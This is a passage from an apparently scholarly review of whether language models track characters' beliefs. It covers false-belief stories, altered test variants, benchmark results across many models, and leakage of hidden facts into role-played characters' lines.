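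Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Position*, based on a distinction between literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) and functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to them). We can learn a lot about people from a test of prediction, because people who can predict an opponent's move will normally use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that we cannot assume language models will do the same.

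In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so random play would average 1 point per round less than the best possible score. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move with 96.8% accuracy but still fell 0.97 points short per round. Acting on its own predictions would have reduced the shortfall to 0.05 points.

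Llama 3 70B fell 0.24 points short per round even when the researchers told it the opponent's next move, so failing to understand the opponent was not the whole problem. A simple learning program that started with no knowledge of the game fell only 0.08 short. By contrast, a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 played almost perfectly against these opponents, but only 64% of its explicit predictions were right.

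The two papers disagree about whether the underlying process matters. Riemer and colleagues care whether a model adapts successfully and say that it makes no practical difference whether it has an explicit model of the other agent. Hu and colleagues are mainly interested in the process. That is also more relevant to John's book, because a learned response to wording could produce suitable behaviour too. But Riemer and colleagues' results are a good reason not to rely on direct questions alone. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the same gap in BigToM, where it was right about 98% of false beliefs but only 81% of the actions that followed from them.

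More recent work has found the gap in newer models. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real counselling, emotional support and persuasion dialogues. Most identified a speaker's mental state from the conversation at least 80% of the time. The researchers then gave the models only a description of the speaker's mental state and had them choose which of four continuations fitted it. Most scored close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, or below it. Scores below chance suggest that something about the wrong options led the models to choose them instead of guessing. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, choosing the right continuation about 83% of the time. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports a related failure in 16 models that process both images and text. Instructing them to reason about other agents' beliefs at a specified depth did not reliably change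 how they behaved.

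## Do continuations change when a character's observation changes?

Continuations shift in many models when a character's observation changes, but in small or older models the shift is often too weak to change which answer is more likely. Much of the evidence comes from one set of stories, which Trott and colleagues wrote for their 2022 experiment so that GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. In one story, Sean puts his book in a box and Anna later moves it to a basket. In the true-belief version, Sean watches her move it and then goes to the kitchen. In the false-belief version, she moves it while he is in the kitchen. Both versions end with Sean coming back to read, followed by the unfinished sentence "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".

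Each of the 12 stories has 16 versions, which makes 192 passages. The versions differ in whether the character sees the move, which of the two final sentences appears, which location comes first, and which comes last. The model was text-davinci-002, the same GPT-3 model that wrote about Pat and the bowling ball.

GPT-3's log-odds for the original location were reliably higher when the character had missed the move. This held for both final sentences, and the effect was stronger after "goes to get". GPT-3 gave the correct location the higher probability in 74.5% of passages. When it could generate any word, it was right 73.4% of the time, so restricting the choice to two words had made little difference to its accuracy. The smallest GPT-3 models did no better than chance.

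### How people did on the same stories

The researchers also recruited 1,156 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one passage, completed the last sentence with a single word, and then answered two check questions about where the object was at the start and at the end. The researchers excluded 513 people for getting a check question wrong, 13 who were not native English speakers, and 17 whose word named neither location. Of the remaining 613, 82.7% completed the sentence correctly.

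Excluding almost half of the participants raised human accuracy considerably. With everyone included, people were right only 55.8% of the time, well below GPT-3. Among those who named one of the two locations, whether or not they passed the checks, the figure was 73.1%, about the same as GPT-3's. People who failed a check but still named a location must therefore have been right only about half the time, as they would be by guessing. Three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, so most of these people probably weren't paying attention. The 82.7% is therefore the better estimate for attentive readers. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-3, though, because its score includes the 14% of items on which it failed at least one check.

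Trott and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3's probabilities could account for people's answers. They built a statistical model that predicted each person's answer from GPT-3's log-odds for the same passage, the type of final sentence and the order of the locations. Adding whether the character had seen the move improved the predictions substantially (χ² = 30.4, p < 0.001), so the character's observation affected people's answers in a way that GPT-3's log-odds did not capture.

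### Forty-one open-weight models

One model is weak evidence about language models in general. In 2026, Trott and colleagues gave the same passages to 41 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. Testing so many models makes false positives likely, so they used a stricter threshold for significance. Fourteen models passed it, and all 14 shifted in the right direction. The other 27 may not all be insensitive, because a small effect can easily miss a strict threshold with only 12 different stories.

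Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above chance (50%). The best score was 74.5%, from an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 13B, and the base version did about as well. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher on average. With model size controlled for, neither instruction tuning nor the amount of training text had a reliable effect.

Larger models did not always score higher, however. OLMo 2 13B outscored the 32B version. The researchers also ran seven larger models, including Llama 3 70B. All seven were sensitive to what the character saw, but the best scored only 73.4%. As with GPT-3, none of the 48 models' log-odds fully accounted for the effect of the observation on people.

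*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* clarifies the role of training text by testing OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at different points in training. The Pythia models, which were trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model did not improve either, despite having more training text. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in the main stage of training. Models seem to need both a large size and a lot of training text to learn this task.

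### "Thinks" and "looks in"

The verb in the last sentence has a surprisingly large effect. GPT-3's log-odds for the original location were 2.93 higher after "thinks" than after "goes to get". One likely reason is the contrast with "knows". Linguists call "know" a factive verb because "John knows the book is in the box" implies that the book is there. "Think" doesn't imply this. A narrator who agreed with John could have said "knows", so "thinks" suggests that John is wrong.

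Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the 192 passages to 17 open-weight models. They also searched the training data of the OLMo 2 models and confirmed that the passages were not in it. Here too, "thinks" raised accuracy on false-belief stories and lowered it on true-belief ones. These are the percentages of correct answers for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the main stage of training:

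| Story and final verb | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| Missed the move, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| Saw the move, "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Saw the move, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |

After "thinks", the 13B model chose the original location in 94% of the stories where the character missed the move, but also in 81% of those where the character watched it happen.

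Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. This is correct for accuracy, but in the same results, sensitivity to what the character saw rises with model size. After "goes to get", the 1B model chooses the original location 2 percentage points more often when the character missed the move than when the character saw it. The difference is 4, 44 and 58 points for the 7B, 13B and 32B models. After "thinks", the four differences are 4, 25, 13 and 33 points. The two largest models therefore lose accuracy on true-belief stories because they choose the original location more often overall, even though they respond more to what the character saw than the smallest model does.

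The verb can outweigh what a character has just done. In one story, Marta moves wine from the garage to the fridge. She knows it is in the fridge, but OLMo 2 13B on average favoured the original location in sentences of the form "Marta thinks the wine is in the".

Kouwenhoven and colleagues produced a similar effect without changing the prompt. They recorded the difference in OLMo 2 7B Instruct's internal activations between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of 11 stories, then added it to the model's activations while it processed the twelfth story. When that story ended in "goes to get", the model behaved more as if the story had ended in "thinks", getting more false-belief versions right and more true-belief versions wrong. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect. Adding it to false-belief stories that already ended in "thinks" made the answers worse, so it was not a perfect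 substitute for the word.

People show the same bias. In the 2026 study by Trott and colleagues, the verb's effect on people was at the 49th percentile of its effects on the 41 models, but what the character saw affected people more than it affected any of the models. A general lack of responsiveness to the story therefore doesn't explain why the models respond less to what the character saw.

Trott and colleagues suggest that the effect of "thinks" depends mostly on that one word, so a model can learn it from how people use the word. What Sean saw differs from story to story, so a reader has to work it out from who was in the room and when. This explanation fits the data, but excluding people who had lost track of the object may also have made the observation's effect look larger in the human sample.

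### Frontier models

Trott and colleagues tested 41 models but left out the strongest ones from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because those companies reveal too little about how they train them. The top score of 74.5% therefore doesn't show how well the best models can do.

Language models now make hardly any mistakes on simple stories. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers for a musical instrument that had been moved. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container where the character believed the instrument was, and 0% to the one where it actually was. Adults in a 2007 study gave the actual location a higher probability when they knew the instrument was there, a bias that psychologists call the curse of knowledge. GPT-5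 did not show this bias, so its estimates were more accurate than people's but less humanlike.

A harder test is whether a model acts on what someone else has seen. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) had 28 models play a text game in which two teams watch objects go in and out of containers. At the end of each scenario, one player has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns a point. Before that, the model can tell another player what is there or ask them, either of which carries a half-point penalty, or do nothing without penalty. It should tell its teammate only if the teammate would otherwise get the answer wrong.

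In one task, the teammate either stays in the room or leaves and misses a change. In another, the teammate always leaves, and what they believe about the container turns out to be either true or false. Here are the percentages of correct choices for four models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The last row shows how a player would do by telling the teammate the answer whenever the teammate had left the room:

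| Player | Teammate stays or leaves | Teammate always leaves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 98 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 63 |
| Simple rule | 100 | 50 |

Three of the models scored about the same as the simple rule. They may have responded to the teammate's absence without accounting for whether the teammate had missed anything important. GPT-5.2-chat did much better than the rule on the second task, so it must have used more than that rule.

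The other four models were among six that Ackerman asked what the teammate believed was in the container, and the six were right 99.7% of the time. This question covered only false-belief scenarios, so a model could pass by always naming the object the teammate saw first. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, average accuracy on the second task rose from 64% to 97% across seven models. So most of these models could report a belief and could act on one stated in the prompt, but they often failed to infer a belief and act on it in a single step. The best models got nearly everything right when they could reason in writing first.

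Another of Ackerman's results is evidence that the more successful models were tracking beliefs. Adding irrelevant events to a scenario did not consistently change their accuracy when they answered without reasoning. Adding changes to what the players knew or believed, while keeping the number of events the same, made the models less accurate.

Models did worst when their own character might have missed something. In one scenario, an opponent puts an apple in a box, and the model's character leaves while the others stay. The opponents could have swapped the apple, so the model should ask its teammate what is in the box. Without reasoning, GPT-5 did nothing in this scenario, and no model did notably better than chance on the task. The ten people who played the game found it about as easy as the other tasks. With reasoning, some recent models reached the human level. The same weakness could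 matter when a model writes as a first-person narrator who was out of the room.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual task by giving models a belief to produce in a character. The models had to move people and objects between rooms so that the character would see only what would lead to that belief. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. On the false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did worse. The comparison with people is rough because the human participants used a drag-and-drop interface and had to pass two screening tasks.

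Both models and people had more trouble producing false beliefs than true ones, probably because false beliefs require hiding something. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did much worse at planning than at answering questions about equivalent stories. Its odds of succeeding at a false-belief task were about eight times lower when it had to plan. GPT-5 did about equally well at planning and answering questions.

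*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with people in economic games where players have to infer an opponent's strategy from past moves. GPT-5 matched people in one game and beat them in another.

Recalling what someone used to believe may be a separate difficulty. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) tested six models on conversations in which a speaker changes their mind. In one example, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings and then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. Given four options, the models identified the speaker's current belief 63.9% of the time but the earlier belief only 27.7% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 8B answered 12.1% of the questions about earlier beliefs correctly, probably because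 it often chose the new belief instead.

A model would need the earlier belief to write Alex's account of why he turned up without a booking. Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest of the six models, identified the earlier belief 40.9% of the time. None of the six was a frontier model, so the results don't show whether the best current models have the same problem.

### What the gap implies about learning from language

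Psychologists have long debated how much of children's understanding of beliefs comes from language. Children hear verbs such as "think" and "know", sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", and conversations between people who know different things. A base model is a useful test case because it is trained only on text. The continuations from OLMo 2 13B's base version change with what characters see, so text alone must be enough to teach a model at least some of this sensitivity.

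GPT-3 is a less clear example because the version that scored 74.5% was instruction-tuned. The original base model of the same size was right only 60.4% of the time when it could answer with any word.

The models also need far more language than children do. Trott and colleagues cite estimates that a child hears between 30 and 110 million words by the age of ten, while GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 billion. In *Developmental Trajectories*, models began to beat chance only after training on orders of magnitude more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. So a model learning something from text is weak evidence that a child could learn it from far less language.

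The gap between models and people doesn't show that people need an innate ability or experience beyond language, because a better learner might get more out of the same text. The statistical test shows that these models' log-odds don't fully explain the human effect, but a model's log-odds are an imperfect measure of what can be learned from the text.

The success of frontier models doesn't show that language alone is enough to learn to track what characters know, because their training goes well beyond predicting text. It often includes rewards for good answers, and the companies don't publish the details. In 2022, Trott and colleagues avoided models trained on human feedback because the behaviour of such models no longer reflects the statistics of language alone.

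A base model that matched people exactly might still have learned the skill differently. People who already understand beliefs wrote its training text, so it could learn to imitate the results of an ability they acquired by other means. That text also includes many stories like Sean's. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest training a model on text without any standard false-belief stories, which would test how much its success depends on having read them.

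## Could the wording of the prompt explain the effect?

Stories like the one about John's book are common in psychology textbooks and articles. A language model could learn a template from them that has slots for the names, the object and the two locations, and ends with the character looking in the first location. Testing the model on new stories with the same plot would not reveal this, because the template works with any names, object and locations.

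In the strongest version of this hypothesis, the model has more templates, such as one for characters who watch the move. It could then pass both conditions without linking what a character sees to what the character believes. But if an unfamiliar detail lets John find out about the move, such a model should still predict that he will look in the old location.

### Sixteen prompts per task

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, used 40 tasks to try to rule out simple templates as an explanation. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the false-belief stories. Half are about moved objects and half about misleading labels. In one label story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label without looking inside, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate.

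Each task also has three true-belief versions. In the moved-object tasks, the character sees the move, hears about it, or comes back after the other person has returned the object to its original place. In the label tasks, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. All four stories also appear with the two locations or contents swapped. The model completes two sentences for each of the eight stories, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. It solves the task only if it gets all 16 right.

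Suppose a model follows the facts correctly but always sends the character to the first location and always has Sam believe the label. It gets all eight factual sentences right. It also gets the belief right in the false-belief story, in the version where the object is back in its place or the label is correct, and in the reversed versions of both. So it gives 12 correct answers out of 16 in every task but solves no tasks.

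The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks (90% of those about labels and 60% of those about moved objects). GPT-3.5 and the older text-davinci-003 each solved 20%. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, solving 75% and 20% of the tasks would correspond to answering about 98% and 90% of individual prompts correctly. This conversion is rough because real mistakes tend to cluster in particular stories. Kosinski compares GPT-4's score with that of six-year-olds, but studies of children rarely use such a strict scoring rule.

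The true-belief versions greatly lowered the older model's score. In an earlier version of the study, which had only false-belief stories, text-davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks. Its score fell to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories and to 20% when he added the true-belief versions. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%.

A model that had memorised similar stories could adapt them to all eight versions using a handful of templates, because the characters find out about the move in familiar and explicit ways, such as watching it or hearing about it. Kosinski goes too far in arguing that even such a model would need something like theory of mind.

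### A bag that Sam can see through

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to the first version of Kosinski's study by altering two of its stories in eight ways. In Kosinski's original story about the popcorn, Sam could not see inside the bag. Ullman removed that sentence and made the bag out of transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside". These are the probabilities from text-davinci-003:

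| Unfinished sentence | Original bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| Sam believes the bag is full of … | chocolate 99%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 95%, popcorn 0% |
| Sam is delighted to find it. She loves eating … | chocolate 82%, popcorn 14% | chocolate 36%, popcorn 58% |

After the first sentence, the model hardly responds to the change in what Sam can see. After the second, the log-odds of "chocolate" against "popcorn" fall from about 1.8 to −0.5 (natural log), so the model now prefers the correct answer, "popcorn".

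Ullman had at first reported that the model failed with both. The original prompt turned out to contain an extra space before "Sam finds the bag", which was enough to make "chocolate" the more likely word again, at 53%. A model that changes its answer because of an extra space is not robust, so a single wrong answer from it is weak evidence about what it can do.

The model also gave "chocolate" a probability of at least 87% when Sam could not read, when a friend had told her about the popcorn and she believed the friend, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

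The other four alterations are to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. The most telling one asks where Mark thinks the cat is. The model gave "basket" a probability of 99%, even though Mark had put the cat in the box himself. Transparency can't explain this mistake, because Mark doesn't need to see through anything. But the model may have been misled by a sentence saying that neither John nor Mark knows what happened while they were away, which could suggest that Mark is mistaken too.

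Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions but cannot work out 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned a general method. Kosinski replies that eight examples cannot establish how often a model fails, and that the model might have failed the transparent-container examples only because it doesn't understand transparency. Kosinski is right that a failure is evidence against belief tracking only if we can rule out other causes, since someone who knows how to multiply may still get 213 × 261 wrong in their head.

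Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, provided a larger sample by writing up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's false-belief stories. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly in the original moved-object stories. When someone trustworthy told the character about the move, it got 83.3% right. It did much worse on three other alterations, where an older model scored higher:

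| Alteration | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| The object is on the containers instead of in them | 71.4% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% |

A confused model would guess between the two containers and score about 50%. A score of 0% suggests that the model consistently followed a wrong rule, as the template hypothesis predicts. But GPT-4 usually answered correctly when the character heard about the move, so it was not using one fixed ending for every story. The older model's higher scores may also be misleading, because the correct answer in all three alterations is the object's current location. A model that tends to name that location would do well without tracking anyone's belief.

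Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons models might learn such a rule. Writers seldom mention the obvious, so there are few stories in which a character comes back and sees where the object is. Instruction-tuned models may also treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label that the character has no reason to believe.

### Does the model miss an inference or lack a concept of belief?

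Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, investigated why models fail when the container is transparent. They took 14 label stories, added a few words at a time, and sampled 20 answers to each version. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". These are GPT-4's scores:

| What the story says | Correct answers |
|---|---|
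| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Spelling out what "transparent" means made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped, but GPT-4 was usually right only when the story said she recognized the contents. Prompt length doesn't explain this, because the version in which she recognizes what the label says is just as long. The word "inside" may explain part of the improvement, since the "visualizes" version also contains it and scored 56%. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than human theory of mind.

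The first half of that conclusion is reasonable if pattern matching means repeating a stock ending, because GPT-4 changed its answer when the story stated what Anna knew. But the hypothesis here is that models fail to link perception to belief. The successful version states that Anna recognizes the ice cream, so the model no longer has to work out what she knows from what she can see. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could use a statement of what a character knows, but not that it could infer that knowledge.

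Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, blame many of these errors on the models' limited knowledge of the physical world. They point out that a model trained only on language has never seen a transparent bag. However, GPT-4 did no better when the story said that anyone could see inside. It had the most trouble inferring that Anna would know what was in the container after looking at it, which requires knowledge of people rather than of materials.

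People find some of the altered stories difficult too. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave such stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Adults know that people can see through glass, so failing such a story doesn't show that a reader lacks a concept of belief. Strachan and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether people and models stuck to a familiar script or overlooked the physical details. The human results make the models' failures less conclusive, but they don't show that the models failed for the same reason.

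### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, automated the search for difficult stories. Their program, ExploreToM, builds stories out of actions such as entering a room, moving an object, telling someone a fact or watching in secret. It records what each character believes after every action, so it can work out the correct answers without a language model. A person who checked 100 of these answers agreed with 99.

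The program tests a model on partial stories, up to 50 in each search, and focuses on extending the ones the model gets wrong. The researchers ran it on 18 types of story, which differ in the actions they allow. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 9% to 77% across the types, and Llama 3.1 70B's ranged from 0% to 75%. The two models had their lowest scores on different types.

Choosing stories because a model fails on them lowers its score even if the stories are no harder than others. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. We give it 50 stories with five questions each and keep only the story on which it does worst. There is about a 95% chance that it got at most two of that story's five questions right, which would make its reported accuracy 40% or less. The 9% and 0% are also the lowest of 18 scores for each model. They show that the program can find stories on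 which the models do very badly, but they don't measure how often the models would fail on ordinary stories.

Bad luck explains at most part of the effect, however. On a wider set of belief questions, GPT-4o scored 61% on stories selected against itself, 68% on those selected against Llama, and 74% on those selected against a third model, Mixtral. GPT-4o's mistakes played no part in choosing the last two sets, but it got at least a quarter of the questions wrong on each.

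Many of these mistakes may have little to do with separating one character's view from another's. GPT-4o got 58% right when the answer depended on which character the question was about, but only 37% right when every character would have given the same answer. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models were failing to keep track of events. Reliance on a template could also contribute, because a model that answers as if somebody is mistaken would do badly when every character knows what has happened.

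Sclar and colleagues also generated stories at random. In at least 78% of them, no question had an answer that depended on whose belief it was about. If ordinary text is similar, a model can predict most of it without tracking separately what each person knows.

### Newer models and harder questions

The models in the original dispute are now outdated. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) contains new versions of Ullman's altered stories, with different characters and objects.

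Some wrong answers to these stories would not count against a model. In one story, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is away. Adu comes back into the room, and the story ends by saying that he doesn't know what happened while he was gone. The story doesn't say that he looks around, so a model that answers "bag" could be describing what he believes as he walks in.

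Correct answers are also less informative than they would have been in 2023. Ullman worried that publishing a full set of alterations would help future models pass them, and that passing would not show what those models had learned. The eight alterations have been public for more than three years, and changing the names and objects does not make this type of story unfamiliar to a model.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces new stories for questions about beliefs within beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. This question is easy if all four watched the cake's last move together, because that one event settles the answer. The paper therefore counts how many different events each question depends on. It takes the chain one person at a time, starting with what Amy thinks and then what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and finds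 the latest event that settles each step. In Hi-ToM, an older benchmark, only 2.5% of the four-person questions depend on four different events.

Every main question in the new benchmark, HopToM, depends on as many events as there are people in the chain. Without extended thinking, GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 92% of questions about one person's belief but 32.5% of four-person questions. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% to 16%. Extended thinking raised the average score on four-person questions to 60.5% across the four frontier models tested. Step-by-step reasoning brought Claude Opus 5.5 to 93% on one-person questions in the prose versions of the stories.

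A shortcut can still work if a simpler question happens to have the same answer. You and colleagues separated out these cases for two open-weight models, using questions that involve at least two people:

| Model | A shortcut gives the right answer | No shortcut does |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 64% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56% | 10% |

Without this split, the models would appear much better at nested beliefs than they are. Most of these shortcuts involve answering a simpler question about belief, such as what Amy thinks instead of what Amy thinks Ben thinks. They are not story templates. When Gemma made this kind of mistake, You and colleagues blocked its access to one paragraph of the story at a time. In 81% of cases, the paragraph that supported the simpler belief had the largest effect on the answer, so Gemma was using evidence from the story, but for the wrong belief.

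People also struggled with the four-person questions. Twenty participants, who could not reread the stories while answering, got 6.7% of them right, compared with 41.7% of similar questions that allowed a shortcut. Low scores on the four-person questions are therefore poor evidence that a model cannot track a single character's belief.

### Telling a template from tracking

Many of these results fit both explanations:

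| Pattern of answers | Using templates | Tracking what the character knows |
|---|---|---|
| Passes ordinary false-belief stories | Fits | Fits |
| Also passes when the character watches or hears about the move | Fits if there are several templates | Fits |
| Chooses the old location when the containers are transparent | Fits | Fits if the model misses that the character can see inside |
| Says that the person who moved the object expects it in the old place | Fits | Hard to explain |
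| Passes when the character finds out in an unfamiliar way | Hard to explain | Fits |

For the transparent containers, a control question about what the character can see would help to tell the two explanations apart.

Ackerman found that GPT-4o Mini answered only 16% of questions about a teammate's false belief correctly, and that every wrong answer named what was really in the container. Following the familiar template would have produced the correct answer, which was what the teammate last saw. The mistakes therefore count against both tracking and the template, and suggest that the model was reporting the container's actual contents.

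A correct answer about where John will look is also weak evidence that the model tracks his other beliefs. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly predicts Bob will look for a ball in the box where he last saw it, but wrongly says Bob believes that Alice, who moved the ball, thinks it is in the basket. Since Bob missed the move, he should assume that Alice also thinks the ball is in the box. A template for where people search could produce the correct answer about Bob's search without producing his belief about what Alice thinks.

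The best evidence that a model tracks what a character knows would be a set of answers that all change together. Suppose John sees Mary's reflection in a shop window as she moves the book from the box to the basket. The model should then say that John will look in the basket, tell Ann that the book is there and not be surprised to find the box empty. If the reflection shows only the ceiling, all three answers should change back.

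## When a model writes a character's lines, does it leave out what the character could not know?

Suppose a prompt says that Mary moved John's book to the basket while he was out, and that Ann later asks him whether he has heard anything about it. A model writing John's reply can use any word, and "basket" is one of the most relevant words in the prompt. To write a believable reply, the model has to leave that word out, although nobody has asked it what John knows.

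Leaving out what a character could not know is harder than naming what a character believes. In a false-belief story, the model can answer with the character's false belief, such as John's belief that the book is in the box. In many conversations, the character has no belief about the hidden fact and should say they don't know, rather than leak the fact by using it in a reply.

Leaks of information a character could not know are a practical problem for video games and social simulations. The software often keeps a record of the whole scene, including who can hear whom, and passes all of it to a model that writes one character's lines.

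### Twin scenes and net use

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) measured leaks of knowledge a character could not have in 480 short scenes. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A character who knows no Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what they said. The model can translate the Spanish, but the character can't, so the character's reply should not mention a mirror or a warehouse.

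Every scene has a twin in which only the hidden object and place are different, because a character might mention a warehouse by chance. The two scenes form a counterfactual prompt pair. In the pairs about John, the continuation should change because what he sees changes, but here the character's reply should stay the same because the character cannot perceive the difference.

Zhang gives each reply the score

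D = I(target) − I(foil).

I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own scene, and 0 otherwise. I(foil) is defined the same way for the object or place from the twin scene. Zhang reports net use, the average of D over many replies, in percentage points.

In one pair of scenes, a volunteer, Mira Sen, is present when Alex says that the glove is in the church, but the scene record marks the remark as inaudible to her. In the twin scene, Alex says instead that the broom is in the stairwell. In both, a companion then asks Mira what she has learned about the item and its location. Writing as Mira in the first scene, the model Qwen3.5-9B replied, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church". The reply names the target and not the foil, so D is 1 − 0 = 1. In the twin scene, the model named the broom and the stairwell, so D is again 1. In a separate run, however, the same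 model correctly answered that Mira had not heard the remark.

Here is how different kinds of reply would score:

| Mira's reply | D when the glove is in the church | D when the broom is in the stairwell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what Alex said | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses the church both times | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Says she has heard nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model whose characters never revealed anything would also have a net use of zero. Zhang therefore included control scenes in which the character can hear or understand the speech, and measured the share of replies that used the fact. This share, called the permitted use, plays the same role as a true-belief condition.

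### What characters leaked

Zhang first tested 11 open-weight models on scenes with characters from a video game series. Net use averaged 67 points when the speech was in a language missing from the character's list of languages, and 72 points when it was in English but the record marked it as inaudible. Every model scored above 45 in both conditions. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies named the target, so the models were taking the facts from the speech.

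Models used the facts in the character's lines even when the companion did not ask for them. For speech in an unknown language, net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next.

Most of the models could correctly say what the character perceived. In scenes with a language the character did not know, ten of the 11 did so for at least 87% of scenes, but net use of information the character could not know was still 68 points on the scenes they got right. In one reply, the character denies understanding the conversation and then reveals part of it: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

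However, models sometimes leak what a character could not know because they misread the scene. In scenes where the character could not hear the speech, Phi-4 recognised this only 34% of the time, and Nemotron-3-Nano 54%. GLM-4.7-Flash always answered that the character understood the foreign language.

Stating more clearly what the character could not know helped, but usually not enough. Adding a sentence saying that the character does not speak the language lowered net use by 33 points on average, but net use fell below 20 for only three of the 11 models.

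Zhang then wrote simpler scenes that covered four ways of missing a fact. These are the results for 96 scenes with invented characters, about whom the models could have learned nothing in training:

| What the character misses | Net use (points) |
|---|---|
| Speech that they cannot hear | 74.7 |
| A private message to someone else | 72.0 |
| An action that they cannot see | 60.6 |
| Speech in a language that they do not know | 35.6 |

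The controls for these scenes change only the marker showing whether the character has access to the fact. Four models that Zhang examined more closely used the fact 93% of the time when the character had access, compared with a net use of 64 points when the character did not. The models responded to what the character could perceive, but far too weakly to keep the fact out of the lines of characters who could not know it.

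The leaks also affected what characters did. The same four models chose which of two places a character would search. Moving the hidden object from place B to place A made them choose A 49 to 63 points more often, depending on how the character had missed where the object was. If the characters had acted only on what they knew, moving the object would have made no difference.

### Proprietary models and changes of format

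Five of the six proprietary models in the study rarely leaked. The first two columns of numbers below are for the game scenes. The last two are for unheard speech in the simpler scenes, before and after Zhang changed the prompt format. All numbers are net use in points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a large open-weight model included for comparison.

| Model | Unknown language | Unheard speech | Simple format | Game format |
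|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 9 | 0 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26 | 8 | <1 | 13 |
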